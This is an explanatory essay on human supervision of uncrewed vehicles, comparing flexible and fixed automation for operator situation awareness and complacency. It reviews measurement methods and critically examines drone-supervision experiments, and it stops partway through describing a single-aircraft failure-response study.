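# Situation awareness and complacency under flexible and fixed automation of uncrewed vehicles

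## Flexible and fixed automation, and the claim that delegation keeps supervisors aware

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard. Controlling one remotely has often taken several people. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each military drone then flying over Afghanistan had four to five controllers, all fully occupied with low-level control of the aircraft, its sensors or its other systems. Their work was part of a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that aimed to have one person control five or more combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. Because nobody can fly five aircraft by joystick at once, the person in charge has to set tasks for vehicles that largely fly themselves and then monitor them. Human factors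 researchers, who study how people and machines work together, call this supervisory control.

Under fixed automation, the designer decides before the mission how much of the work the machines do, and the supervisor cannot change it. Under flexible automation, the supervisor decides during the mission and can delegate more or less as it proceeds. Advocates of flexible automation expect it to balance the workload. They also make the bolder claim that supervisors who keep deciding what the vehicles should do will know better what the vehicles are doing and notice sooner when something goes wrong.

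### One mission, three arrangements

Suppose one operator is supervising three camera drones on patrol over a valley and receives a report of a suspicious lorry at the northern end. A drone has to fly there, photograph the lorry and return to its patrol. The operator or the automation must choose the drone, plan its route and decide whether the photograph is good enough.

Under fixed, or static, automation, the designer answered those questions long before take-off. The software picks the nearest drone, plots a route and sends it off, perhaps after the operator presses a key to consent, and it handles every target the same way. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) described this as the traditional way to automate. Designers set both the type of automation (the part of human information processing that the machine supports, such as sensing or deciding) and its level (how control is divided between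 person and machine).

With adaptable automation, the operator makes that division and can change it. She might enter the lorry's position and leave everything else to the software. An hour later, with a more delicate target, she might choose the drone herself, rule out any route over the village and leave only the flying to the software. Taylor's example is an aircraft's autopilot, because the pilot can adjust its level of automation at any time.

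Adaptive automation also changes its share of the work during the mission, but the system makes the change. If the operator starts to answer messages late, the software might take over choosing the drone and return that task to her once she has caught up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has reviewed the technique for use in power plants, names poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers. Authors do not always distinguish "adaptable" from "adaptive". Miller (2005), for example, describes a system in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* in which the person does nearly all of the adapting.

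The best-known scale of automation "levels", by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten steps and ranks machines by how freely they act. At the top step, the machine acts without asking or telling anyone. In the same chapter, Miller argued that the level of automation also depends on how broad a task the machine accepts and how many resources it controls. His example is a task called "Overfly target", in which a drone takes off, flies to the target, photographs it and withdraws. The operator can command the whole task, command its parts, or specify each waypoint of the route. She can also set the machine's authority separately for each part, choosing from seven grades. These range from full authority, with no duty even to report, through acting unless she overrides and acting only after she approves, down to commenting on plans she makes herself and, lastly, no authority.

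The operator in the valley, with three drones and four parts to each task, could therefore have a dozen settings to keep in mind. Knowing what the automation is currently set to do is called mode awareness. Fixed automation requires little of it because the settings never change. Adaptable automation requires more, although the operator at least makes each change herself, while adaptive automation can change a setting when she is looking elsewhere. Delegation, which advocates recommend for keeping operators aware, therefore also gives them more to track.

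Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber's defence of level-of-automation scales, questioned whether the scales predict how people will perform and whether they offer designers of highly automated systems anything useful. Even if that criticism is too harsh, the word "level" can mislead. Two experiments can both compare a "high" with a "low" level when one varied the breadth of the task and the other varied the need for permission, and there is no reason to expect these changes to affect the operator in the same way.

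In this literature, delegating means giving automation a goal, task or constraint in as much detail as the supervisor chooses. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome, while the automation has some freedom in how to reach it and must report if it cannot comply. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to delegate. In the lorry example, the operator may state a goal (a photograph of the lorry), lay down a plan (drone 2 goes up the east ridge, then turns in and photographs), name something to avoid (the village), name something to include (a pass over the bridge), or give a general policy (staying unseen matters more than speed).

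A play is a named, ready-made plan that the operator can call and then adjust. The idea is modeled on American football, where a quarterback calls a play in a few words and the other players, who all know it, work out their own movements within it.

### What a supervisor can lose

In a standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what comes next. In the valley, the operator perceives that drone 2 has a third of its fuel left. She understands that this is not enough for the trip to the lorry and the flight home. She anticipates that if drone 3 goes instead, the southern end will be uncovered for ten minutes. A supervisor can perceive the facts without understanding them or anticipating what comes next, which makes awareness hard to measure.

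Automation threatens all three parts through the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who steers a vehicle learns about it continually from how it responds to her actions. Without that feedback, someone who only watches tends to understand the process less well and, when the automation fails, needs longer to work out what has happened and recover. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki lists this problem, loss of situation awareness, complacency and surprises caused by automation as the negative consequences that people often suffer when they work with machines that can sense, decide and act. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) notes that the passive monitor often still has overall responsibility. It also cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy as evidence that people cannot simply forget a task once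 a machine does all of it.

Supervisors of uncrewed vehicles are badly placed to take manual control. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expected army operators to supervise numerous air and ground robots and to intervene by hand only occasionally. An operator who has to intervene will therefore have had little recent practice and may well be attending to another vehicle.

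Complacency means checking the automation less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so its failures may go unnoticed. An operator who seldom checks a nearly perfect route planner may therefore be using her time well. Automation bias is a related failing in which a person, despite available contrary information, either follows wrong automated advice (a commission error) or misses an event because the aid gave no prompt (an omission error).

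Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied both kinds of error for NASA, describes in *Automation* an experiment she ran with 80 students on a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce 6 events in 100 and gave wrong advice on another 6. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them resisted all six.

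Students with the aid still did better overall in that experiment, giving about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. An average performance score can therefore rise even when people detect far fewer automation failures. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, believing that about 82 per cent of its directives were correct when 94 per cent were. They followed the aid even though they somewhat distrusted it, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly. This is why researchers separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting (or holding back) on the assumption that the automation is right.

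The students in Skitka's experiment could not adjust their aid, so they were working with fixed automation. The experiment shows how large the problem is, but it did not test whether flexible automation reduces it.

### The case for delegation

Christopher Miller, of Smart Information Flow Technologies, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman made the best-known version of this case in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). They observed that people rarely direct automation as flexibly as they direct one another. They argued that automation the person can adapt may bring better situation awareness, more accurate decisions about when to use the automation, more balanced workload, greater acceptance and better overall performance. Five years earlier, Miller and colleagues had written that most of the benefits arise because the operator stays engaged in creating,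 reviewing and monitoring what the vehicles do, even without controlling every movement.

The first step in the argument from engagement to awareness is that delegating requires at least a rough plan. In the prototype described in *Delegation Architectures*, an operator who picks the mission type "Airfield Denial" must still supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, so she has to think about where the mission will go before she can start it.

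The operator and the planning software share one model of the task, a tree of tasks and sub-tasks, so calling the play commits both to the same sequence of approach, attack and withdrawal. The operator can therefore anticipate roughly where each aircraft should be, including during the stages that the software filled in.

Expectations, in turn, make deviations noticeable. When drone 2 turns west, the operator who sent it up the east ridge sees that something is wrong, while a person who never thought about its route sees only a symbol moving on a map.

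Each step of this argument is plausible, but the comparison with fixed automation may be its weak point, because fixed automation also creates expectations. A system that treats every target alike is easy to predict after a morning's practice, and its operator may know that it sends the nearest drone by the shortest route. Delegation keeps operators more aware only if the expectations they form by planning are more precise, more recent or better attended to than those they form through familiarity with a fixed system.

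Miller and Parasuraman did not measure whether delegation keeps supervisors aware. Their paper reviews the problems of static and adaptive automation, redefines levels of automation, sets out an architecture for delegation, and describes a prototype for planning drone missions, with an example of its use. This makes a good case that engineers can build a delegation interface and that a person could direct several aircraft through it. However, the example has no comparison group, and the paper presents its list of benefits as a reason for developing the method. Evidence on awareness has to come from experiments with operators, including those that used plays in a simulated robot game called RoboFlag.

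If delegation keeps supervisors aware, those who direct the automation should catch more of its errors, or catch them earlier, than those who cannot, when both groups have equally reliable vehicles and use the same amount of automation. The amount has to be matched because people who are free to choose may automate less, and doing more by hand may itself make them more aware. A yoked design controls for this by giving one participant the exact sequence of settings that another chose, so that the two differ only in who had control.

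### Why it might not work

Choosing and instructing a drone take attention that the operator also needs for monitoring. While she works out which drone to send, she is not watching the other two. The designers of playbooks knew that operators have little attention to spare. Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002), in *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, cited earlier work reporting that people doing several tasks at once already spend most of their effort building and updating their awareness.

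A designer can reduce the effort of delegating by making it quick. Miller reported that as few as five selections in his prototype produced a workable plan for several aircraft. But this speed weakens the claim that delegation keeps operators aware, because an operator who made five selections has not thought through much of the plan. Going over the details with the software would teach her more but take longer. In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) accepted this trade-off in general terms, stating that in most circumstances people cannot be aware of everything automation does, and why, if it is to save them any mental work. If the effort of instructing the automation outweighs the gain in awareness, operators should miss errors mostly while composing instructions, and flexible automation should do worse than fixed automation as the number of vehicles and events grows.

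Delegation may also keep the operator engaged only briefly. Calling a play takes seconds, but the flight that follows may take ten minutes, during which she watches a machine carry out a plan, just as she would under fixed automation. Whitlow and colleagues had a similar worry about their own design, noting that it could easily meet the conditions under which Sarter and Woods had found people losing track of automation: a machine with great authority and autonomy, a user with a poor mental model of it, and little visible sign of what it is doing.

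A safeguard in the playbook design could make matters worse. Miller intended the planning software of a real-time system to monitor progress continually and to report when a plan could no longer succeed, for instance because of headwinds or a broken part. An operator who waits for such reports is much like Skitka's students, who did well until the aid gave no alert. If operators became passive in this way, the advantage of delegation would appear soon after an instruction and fade as the play ran on, and operators under both arrangements would miss late failures equally often. An experimenter who planted errors only in the first minute would overestimate that advantage.

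People may trust a plan more because they chose it. An operator who picked the east ridge has a reason to believe it was the right choice, and she may interpret an ambiguous display accordingly. A quick glance at the map is also apt to confirm what she expects to see. If so, people who chose the settings should check less, and miss more, than yoked partners who were given the same settings.

Whether delegation helps an operator notice an error probably depends on the kind of error. If drone 2 leaves the route she gave it, she can detect the fault by comparing the drone's movements with her plan, and the argument for delegation fully applies. If the plan itself is bad, because she marked the wrong lorry or the software filled in a route through restricted airspace, the drone does what she expects and there is no deviation for her to notice. Delegation could therefore make the same operator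 better at detecting faulty execution and worse at detecting faulty plans. An experiment that combined the two kinds of error might report no effect.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

Three years after the paper on delegation, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator neglects the automated task because other things visibly need doing and the automation seems to be working. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They treated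 complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

The account applies directly to a supervisor of several vehicles, because she has competing tasks, but it does not settle whether delegation will help her. Composing an instruction is a manual task that competes with monitoring. However, a good play may relieve her of other manual work, such as entering waypoints, and free some attention for checking. Which effect is larger will depend on the interface and the pace of events.

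The persistence of the effect also weakens one simple argument for delegation, that merely being in charge makes people vigilant. Skitka told her students that the aid was fallible, and they still followed it. If explicit warnings do so little, a feeling of control may not do much either, unless it changes where and when the operator looks. Complacency appears when operators have other tasks to do, so a good detection rate in an experiment where participants only watch one vehicle is weak evidence of how well someone with three drones and a radio would perform.

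Delegation can increase an operator's attention to one vehicle while reducing her attention to others. The operator who has just sent drone 2 to the lorry will probably follow it closely for the next minute and look less at drones 1 and 3. Whether she catches an error may then depend mainly on which drone makes it.

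## How awareness and complacency are measured

Experimenters cannot directly observe what a supervisor knows about her drones, so they infer it from her answers, ratings or actions. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that systems under test commonly have to maintain or improve awareness, but that testers have no single standard method for measuring it. The choice of method affects the case for delegation, because some measures can favour operators who direct the automation even if they watch it no more closely than other operators do.

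### Questions during the mission

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests the operator's knowledge directly. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation at that instant. On the valley patrol, the experimenter might ask where drone 2 is, whether it has enough fuel to reach the lorry and get home, and which part of the valley will be uncovered in five minutes. These questions would test perception, understanding and anticipation in turn. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on how aware the operator thinks she was.

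*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) lists the drawbacks of freezing the task to measure awareness: it disrupts the task, is hard to do outside a simulator, and may test memory instead of awareness. An operator who can read the fuel gauge in half a second has little reason to memorise the reading, so she will seem less aware than she is when asked about it with the screen blank.

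An operator who delegates a task, such as sending drone 2 up the east ridge, can say where the drone is heading by remembering her own order, even if she has not looked at the map since. Operators using fixed automation have no such order to remember, so the delegating group could score higher without monitoring any better. An experimenter can guard against this by freezing the simulation after a drone has departed from its instructions, when the remembered order gives the wrong answer.

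Even so, SAGAT has more evidence behind it than its rivals. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, recommended it as current best practice but acknowledged that it is awkward to use. Some of the evidence linking awareness to performance is probably weaker than it looks. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised a synthesis by Endsley for selecting published results by their statistical significance, which inflates the average effect.

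Experimenters can also ask questions aloud while the mission continues and the displays stay visible. The best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), records both the answer and how long the operator takes to give it. She does not have to remember the fuel level if she knows where to find it, and a quick correct answer counts as good awareness. But the question is an extra task, and it can direct her attention to something she had been neglecting. If she notices that drone 2's fuel is low only because the experimenter asked about it, the question has increased the awareness it was meant to measure.

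### Change detection and false alarms

In a change detection test, the experimenter changes something on the display while the operator works, such as the position of a vehicle's symbol, and the operator presses a key when she notices. The test can run throughout a mission and yields many observations per person, but it mostly measures perception. An operator can see a symbol move without understanding what that means for the mission. She can also miss a trivial change because she was reading something important.

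A count of detected changes doesn't show how readily an operator presses the key to report one. In a hypothetical mission with 100 short intervals, a symbol changes in 50 of them. Operators A and B each report 40 of these changes, a hit rate of 0.80. A also reports a change in 5 of the 50 intervals that had none, a false-alarm rate of 0.10, while B does so in 20 of them, a rate of 0.40.

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells changes from non-changes. The formula is

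$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the area below it. It assumes that the operator's impressions with and without a change follow two normal curves of equal spread. For the two operators:

$$d'_A = z(0.80) - z(0.10) = 0.84 - (-1.28) = 2.12$$

$$d'_B = z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.09$$

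Guessing would give a score of 0. B is therefore about half as sensitive as A, and she matched A's hits by pressing the key on weaker evidence. Operators who feel responsible for the vehicles might also respond on weaker evidence. If an experimenter reported only the share of changes each group detected, readers could mistake that greater willingness to respond for better awareness.

### Why a self-rating can rise while knowledge does not

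The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that the operator completes after the task. It is cheap and does not interrupt her. Salmon et al. point out in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that SART and SAGAT rest on different ideas of awareness. SAGAT follows Endsley's three levels, while SART covers the demands on a person's attention, the attention she has available and her understanding of the situation.

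In the ten-item version, three items rate Demand (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four rate Supply (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity), and three rate Understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation). The overall score is

$$\text{SART} = \text{Understanding} + \text{Supply} - \text{Demand}$$

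with each term the sum of its ratings. An operator who finds a mission calmer and lowers each Demand rating by two points therefore gains six points of "awareness" without learning anything new about her drones.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 participants each monitored a simulated self-driving car in some trials and a drone in others. Depending on the trial, they had four camera views, a vest with 40 vibrating motors that signalled where hazards were, or both. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored. Participants pressed a key when they were ready and said how many had approached, from where and in what order. They then completed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) and a workload questionnaire, the NASA Task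 Load Index.

For the drone, the mean self-rated awareness (SART) score was 15.98 with the four camera views alone and 21.52 with the vest alone and blank screens. Average ratings per item rose from 4.30 to 4.95 for Understanding and from 5.09 to 5.17 for Supply, while Demand fell from 5.76 to 4.67. Multiplying each difference by its number of items gives 1.95 points from Understanding, 0.32 from Supply and 3.27 from Demand. Nearly three-fifths of the 5.54-point rise therefore came from people rating the task as less demanding.

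For cars and drones combined, the vest alone produced a higher overall score than the cameras alone, with a p-value of 0.007. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) The difference in Understanding had a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The vest may still have improved people's knowledge, since it signalled each hazard's position while camera users had to search for it. Accuracy scores for the spoken answers could have shown whether it did, but Wang and colleagues reported none.

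In all six conditions, participants who rated Demand higher also reported more workload, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. If delegation reduces an operator's workload, her SART score will therefore tend to rise even if she knows no more about her vehicles. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the three components separately, which can reduce this problem.

Separate reporting does not solve the more basic problem that people do not know what they have missed. An operator who never noticed drone 2 leaving its route has no reason to lower her rating. Nguyen and colleagues add that people who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good, and that people forget the periods when it was poor. Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* that compared SART with question-based tests found no significant correlation. SART is more useful as a measure of confidence.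 Researchers can compare SART ratings with answers to factual questions to identify operators who feel well informed but are not, and who may therefore see little need to check the automation.

Mission scores are a poor substitute for either kind of test. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A skilled operator may get good results despite knowing little about the current situation.

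### What a missed failure can prove

To study complacency, experimenters usually plant a failure, such as a drone leaving its route or a target that the software does not flag, and count how many operators report it. This measures the outcome that matters in practice, but not its cause. Suppose drone 2 drifts off course and the operator does nothing. Perhaps she had not looked at it for several minutes because it had always flown correctly. She may have looked at it and mistaken the drift for a detour around bad weather, which would be a failure of understanding. Or she may have been dealing with drone 3, which was about to run out of fuel, and had good reason to leave drone 2 alone.

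Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the drone, but people sometimes look at something without taking it in. Asking the operator afterwards what she saw may help to separate a misreading from a failure to look. To attribute a missed failure to complacency, the experimenter also needs a standard for how often she should have looked. The same standard applies to operators who catch the failure, since they may have checked far too rarely and looked at the right moment by chance.

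Agreement with wrong advice is a common measure of reliance. For example, the software recommends the wrong lorry, and the experimenter records whether the operator accepts it. Some people would have picked that lorry without any advice, so the experimenter needs to know how often unaided operators make the same mistake. The experimenter also needs to measure agreement with correct advice, because an operator who rejects every recommendation will never follow a wrong one but is not using the automation sensibly.

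Time to intervene distinguishes an operator who reacts to a failure in five seconds from one who takes a minute, although both count as having detected it. The measure includes the time taken to notice the problem, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. An operator with flexible automation may notice a problem sooner but intervene later, because she has to compose a new instruction while an operator with fixed automation presses an override button. A separate key for reporting problems records when operators notice them, regardless of how long the response takes. The analysis must also account for people who never intervene, because averaging only the other operators' times makes the group look faster than it was.

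Researchers can also measure checking directly, by counting how much of the necessary information an operator inspects before accepting advice. Suppose that verifying a proposed route requires the fuel estimate, the wind forecast, the map of restricted airspace and the positions of the other drones, each on its own page. If she opens only the fuel estimate before accepting, she has checked 25 per cent. The measure works even when the advice is correct, so every recommendation provides data. However, researchers must first determine correctly what a proper check requires. The measure also records only that she opened a page, not that she understood it, and it works badly when the information is always on view, unless the experimenter tracks her eyes.

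### Too few failures to settle the question

Planting many automation failures would give a more precise estimate of how often participants detect them, but it would also teach participants to expect failures and so make them less complacent. Experimenters who want to study a rare, surprising failure may therefore give each participant only one and record whether they detected it, which yields a single yes or no per person.

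In an invented experiment of this kind, 20 people use flexible automation and 20 use fixed automation. Ten of the first group detect their failure and five of the second, so detection is twice as common with flexible automation. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce so uneven a split. It takes the 15 people who detected the failure as given and considers every way of dividing the 40 participants into two groups of 20. The probability that exactly ten of the 15 fall in the flexible group is

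$$\frac{\binom{20}{10}\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{15}} \approx 0.071$$

Splits of 11 to 4 have a probability of about 0.020, and more extreme splits add about 0.004, which makes roughly 0.095. Equally uneven splits in favour of fixed automation are just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.19, well above 0.05.

The experimenter could not conclude either that one arrangement is better or that the two are equally good. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from 4 percentage points in favour of fixed automation to 54 in favour of flexible. The experimenter would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true difference between detection rates of 50 and 25 per cent.

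### The comparison an ideal test needs

Even good measures of awareness and complacency can mislead if the groups differ in more than their freedom to choose how they use the automation. If the flexible group has a better map, for instance, the map could explain why it catches more failures. The ideal test gives both groups the same automation, reliability, displays, training, failures and pace of events, and lets only one group choose how to use the automation. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in a task with uncrewed vehicles, so a busier mission for one group could hide an effect of choice or be mistaken for one.

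A yoked design, which gives one operator the same sequence of settings that another chose, comes close to this ideal, but the timing may not suit the second operator. The operator who chooses can hand over a task just as she becomes busy, and her yoked partner then receives the same change whether or not he is busy. If he misses a failure, bad timing may be the reason. An experimenter can reduce this problem by replaying a participant's own earlier settings to her in a comparable mission with new targets and failures. The automation would then behave much as she likes it to, and the main remaining difference would be whether she was making the choices at the time.

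## Fixed automation in uncrewed-vehicle simulations

Flexible automation can prevent complacency and lost situation awareness only to the extent that fixed automation causes them. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the usual benchmark, found that automating more of a task improves people's routine performance but makes them perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that this trade-off did not appear in realistic, complex work. Students who supervise four simulated drones after two hours of training have a harder job than most laboratory participants but a much less realistic one than control-room operators, so neither finding is enough to predict how fixed automation will affect them.

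### Four drones and four kinds of decision support

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell reported an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves along routes planned before take-off. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in three of the four conditions, also armed and fired the weapons. Each target had to be attacked within a time window, which the operator could ask to postpone. The request was almost certain to succeed if made 15 minutes ahead, but had no chance at the last moment.

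Three people worked in each condition. The "manual" group saw a table of arrival times and deadlines for each drone, while the "passive" group saw the same information as a coloured timeline. For the "active" group, the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested which deadlines to move. The "super-active" group had the timeline without those suggestions, but the software armed and fired by itself, giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Cummings and Mitchell matched these versions to steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 of Sheridan's ten-step scale.

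*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment at greater length. Nine of the participants were Air Force officers or reserve officer training corps members, and none had operated a military drone. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person flew two 30-minute missions with 19 targets. One mission had 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat area or a drone that had to return early, and the other had 13, some less than a minute apart.

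In the quieter mission, the four groups scored about equally well. In the busier one, the active group scored worst and the super-active group best (p = 0.032). Across both missions, the effect of the type of decision support was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The manual group, which had the crudest display, did not score significantly worse than any other group.

The active group's trouble seems to have started with the highlighting. Members of the group tried to fix conflicts far in the future while drones needed immediate attention, and when busy they treated a bottleneck predicted 15 minutes ahead as no less likely than one predicted within the next five. They also kept asking for postponements when there was almost no chance of approval left. The software did no more of the work for this group than for the passive group, so the harm came from what it drew people's attention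 to.

Mitchell and colleagues also watched where people looked. Many in the active and passive groups scheduled their time entirely from the timeline and rarely glanced at the map on the other screen. Some flew drones straight through threat areas shown on the map. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed that an attack was due, then found the drone circling the wrong target. The manual group had a less convenient display, a table of times that they had to compare with a clock on the map screen, so they turned their heads back and forth throughout the mission and saw the map each time.

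The four versions can't be ranked simply from less to more automation, because the super-active version took over the firing but left out the suggestions that had distracted the active group. An experimenter who compared only the active and super-active groups would conclude that more automation is better, while one who compared only the passive and active groups might conclude that it is worse.

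Mitchell and colleagues concluded from the active group's failure that a person short of time can have too many options, and that a designer may help her by limiting them. This lesson also applies to delegation. Every group could ask for postponements, so the option alone did not cause the failure. But an interface that keeps prompting an operator to improve her plan may take more of her attention than the improvement justifies.

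### Awareness scores that partly describe the software

The two accounts of the experiment differ on how the experimenters measured awareness. During each mission, the experimenters sent the operator 12 questions in a chat window, such as how many targets had attack windows starting in the next five minutes. Cummings and Mitchell base their main awareness results on the accuracy of the answers. They report that the super-active group understood the current situation best (p = 0.084 for the difference between groups) and that the groups did not differ in anticipating what would come next.

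According to Mitchell and colleagues, however, the answers did not agree with ratings that an observer compiled from each mission, and the researchers dropped the questions in favour of the ratings. Mitchell and colleagues report the same p-values for the ratings, to the third decimal place, as the shorter paper gives. The finding in both accounts therefore almost certainly rests on the ratings.

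The ratings for understanding had two parts. One was how often a drone took three or more hits in a threat area without the operator stepping in to limit the damage. The other was how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. In the super-active condition, the software fired automatically, so an operator could not leave a drone waiting by forgetting to fire. Mitchell and colleagues had predicted that this would eliminate such delays for planned events. An operator who knew nothing about her drones could have earned a good rating for waiting time, so the super-active group's higher score is poor evidence that more automation improved operators' awareness.

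Mitchell and colleagues classified all the time that drones spent waiting for attention. They attributed 63 per cent of it in the quieter mission, and 72 per cent in the busier one, to operators not realising that a drone needed them. This waiting time had a correlation of −0.89 with the mission score. The same difficulty affects this figure, because a missed target lowered the score and also added 30 seconds of waiting by rule, so the two measures would have moved together to some extent anyway. The breakdown still suggests that operators lost far more time by not noticing a drone than by being slow to instruct it, and that slow instruction took up less time as the mission got busier.

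### Did the operators fire on the wrong targets because they were complacent?

Occasionally, headquarters cancelled a target with a chat message and an audible alert. A super-active drone would still attack the target unless the operator intervened. Cummings and Mitchell observed that the super-active group wrongly destroyed more targets than the passive and active groups, and suggested complacency and possibly automation bias as the cause.

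There is little support for this explanation in the data. The 12 participants wrongly destroyed eight targets in total, seven in the busier mission and one in the quieter one. Each person nominally had three chances to make this error in the busier mission and two in the quieter one, or 36 and 24 across the group, but the actual number depended on where each operator had sent her drones. The differences between the four conditions were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.878). Each condition had only three participants, so one careless person could make a whole group look complacent.

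The manual group destroyed more wrong targets than any other group, even though its members fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues attributed these errors to heavy workload and a scanning routine that had become automatic. They may be right, but if people who fire by hand make the same error at least as often, the error alone is not enough to identify people who rely too much on automation.

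There is also some evidence that the super-active operators were paying attention. They correctly stopped an attack 13 times but used the software's veto box only five times. Mostly they removed the target from the drone's plan instead, which took more steps, and Mitchell and colleagues saw this as a sign of deeper understanding. They also reported that the same group allowed wrong attacks because of complacency. Some operators may have been attentive and others complacent, or the same operator may have been each at different times, but the experiment was too small to tell.

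The number of unexpected events had a much clearer effect than the kind of automation. The busier mission lowered mission scores (p = 0.001) and rated awareness (p = 0.002), and raised the number of wrong targets (p = 0.034). Two operators' flight paths from that mission illustrate overload. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed that it had stopped following its plan, and missed six targets. Two cases prove little about which strategy is better, but they show how an operator can neglect a vehicle because he has too much to do, without misplaced confidence in the automation.

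### When operators check too much

Cummings and Mitchell expected their active group to do well because of earlier Air Force experiments by Ruff and colleagues, in which people supervised up to four drones. In the first experiment, software that proposed actions and waited for consent produced the highest awareness and performance. The second found no such difference.

A later series of Air Force experiments used a simulator that let experimenters set the automation separately for each kind of task. The first experiment, summarised in Ruff and Calhoun's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), compared three levels of automation for route planning, with people supervising either one vehicle or three. Participants took longer to complete the routing task when automation was high, because they checked the proposals of an aid they knew could be wrong.

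The Air Force participants checked their aid's proposals so much that it lost its main advantage, which was speed. This is a drawback of fixed automation, but it is close to the opposite of complacency, which Skitka's students showed when they mostly followed their aid's wrong directives. Whether so much checking was sensible depends on how often the route planner erred and how many of its errors the participants caught, but Ruff and Calhoun's brief account gives neither figure. They concluded that designers should let operators quickly see why the automation proposes what it does, especially when it does most of the work.

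Another remedy would be flexible automation, which would let an operator plan a difficult route herself and leave the easy ones to the software. She would then check proposals only where checking took less work than planning. The experiment did not test whether people can tell in advance which routes those are. Later experiments in the series combined different levels of automation for two successive tasks.

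Ruff and Calhoun also described an experiment that comes close to comparing machine control with shared control. Operators switched their attention between the cameras of two drones that were far apart. In one condition, the picture changed abruptly. In another, the display pulled back from the first camera to a synthetic view from about 12,000 feet, stayed there for two seconds, then descended to the second camera over five seconds. In a third, the operator could steer the high view with a joystick and decide when to begin the descent.

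The transitions helped people decide where to point the new camera, and the results suggested that designers should let operators control the high view. However, the fully automatic version allowed only two seconds at the top, while operators in the other condition could stay as long as they wanted. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledged that a longer automatic pause might work just as well. A yoked design, which matches viewing times across conditions, would have separated the benefit of control from the benefit of time.

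### One aircraft and failures that announce themselves

Williams (2012), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, predicted in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* that a more automated control station would make people complacent and slow to respond to failures. He tested 32 people, 16 of whom were pilots with 73 to 3,000 flight hours. Each person supervised one simulated drone, which handled like a small Cessna, along a 60-mile route that took about 40 minutes.

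The software followed the route automatically for half of the participants. The other half, the "manual" group, clicked buttons to change heading and altitude at each waypoint rather than flying by joystick. During the flight, the experimenter introduced four failures of the engine or the heading control. Each time, a number on the display turned red, and the participant had to press a recovery button. Half of each group also heard an alarm and simulated engine noise. Between failures, participants had to call out nearby aircraft and state the direction of their starting point.

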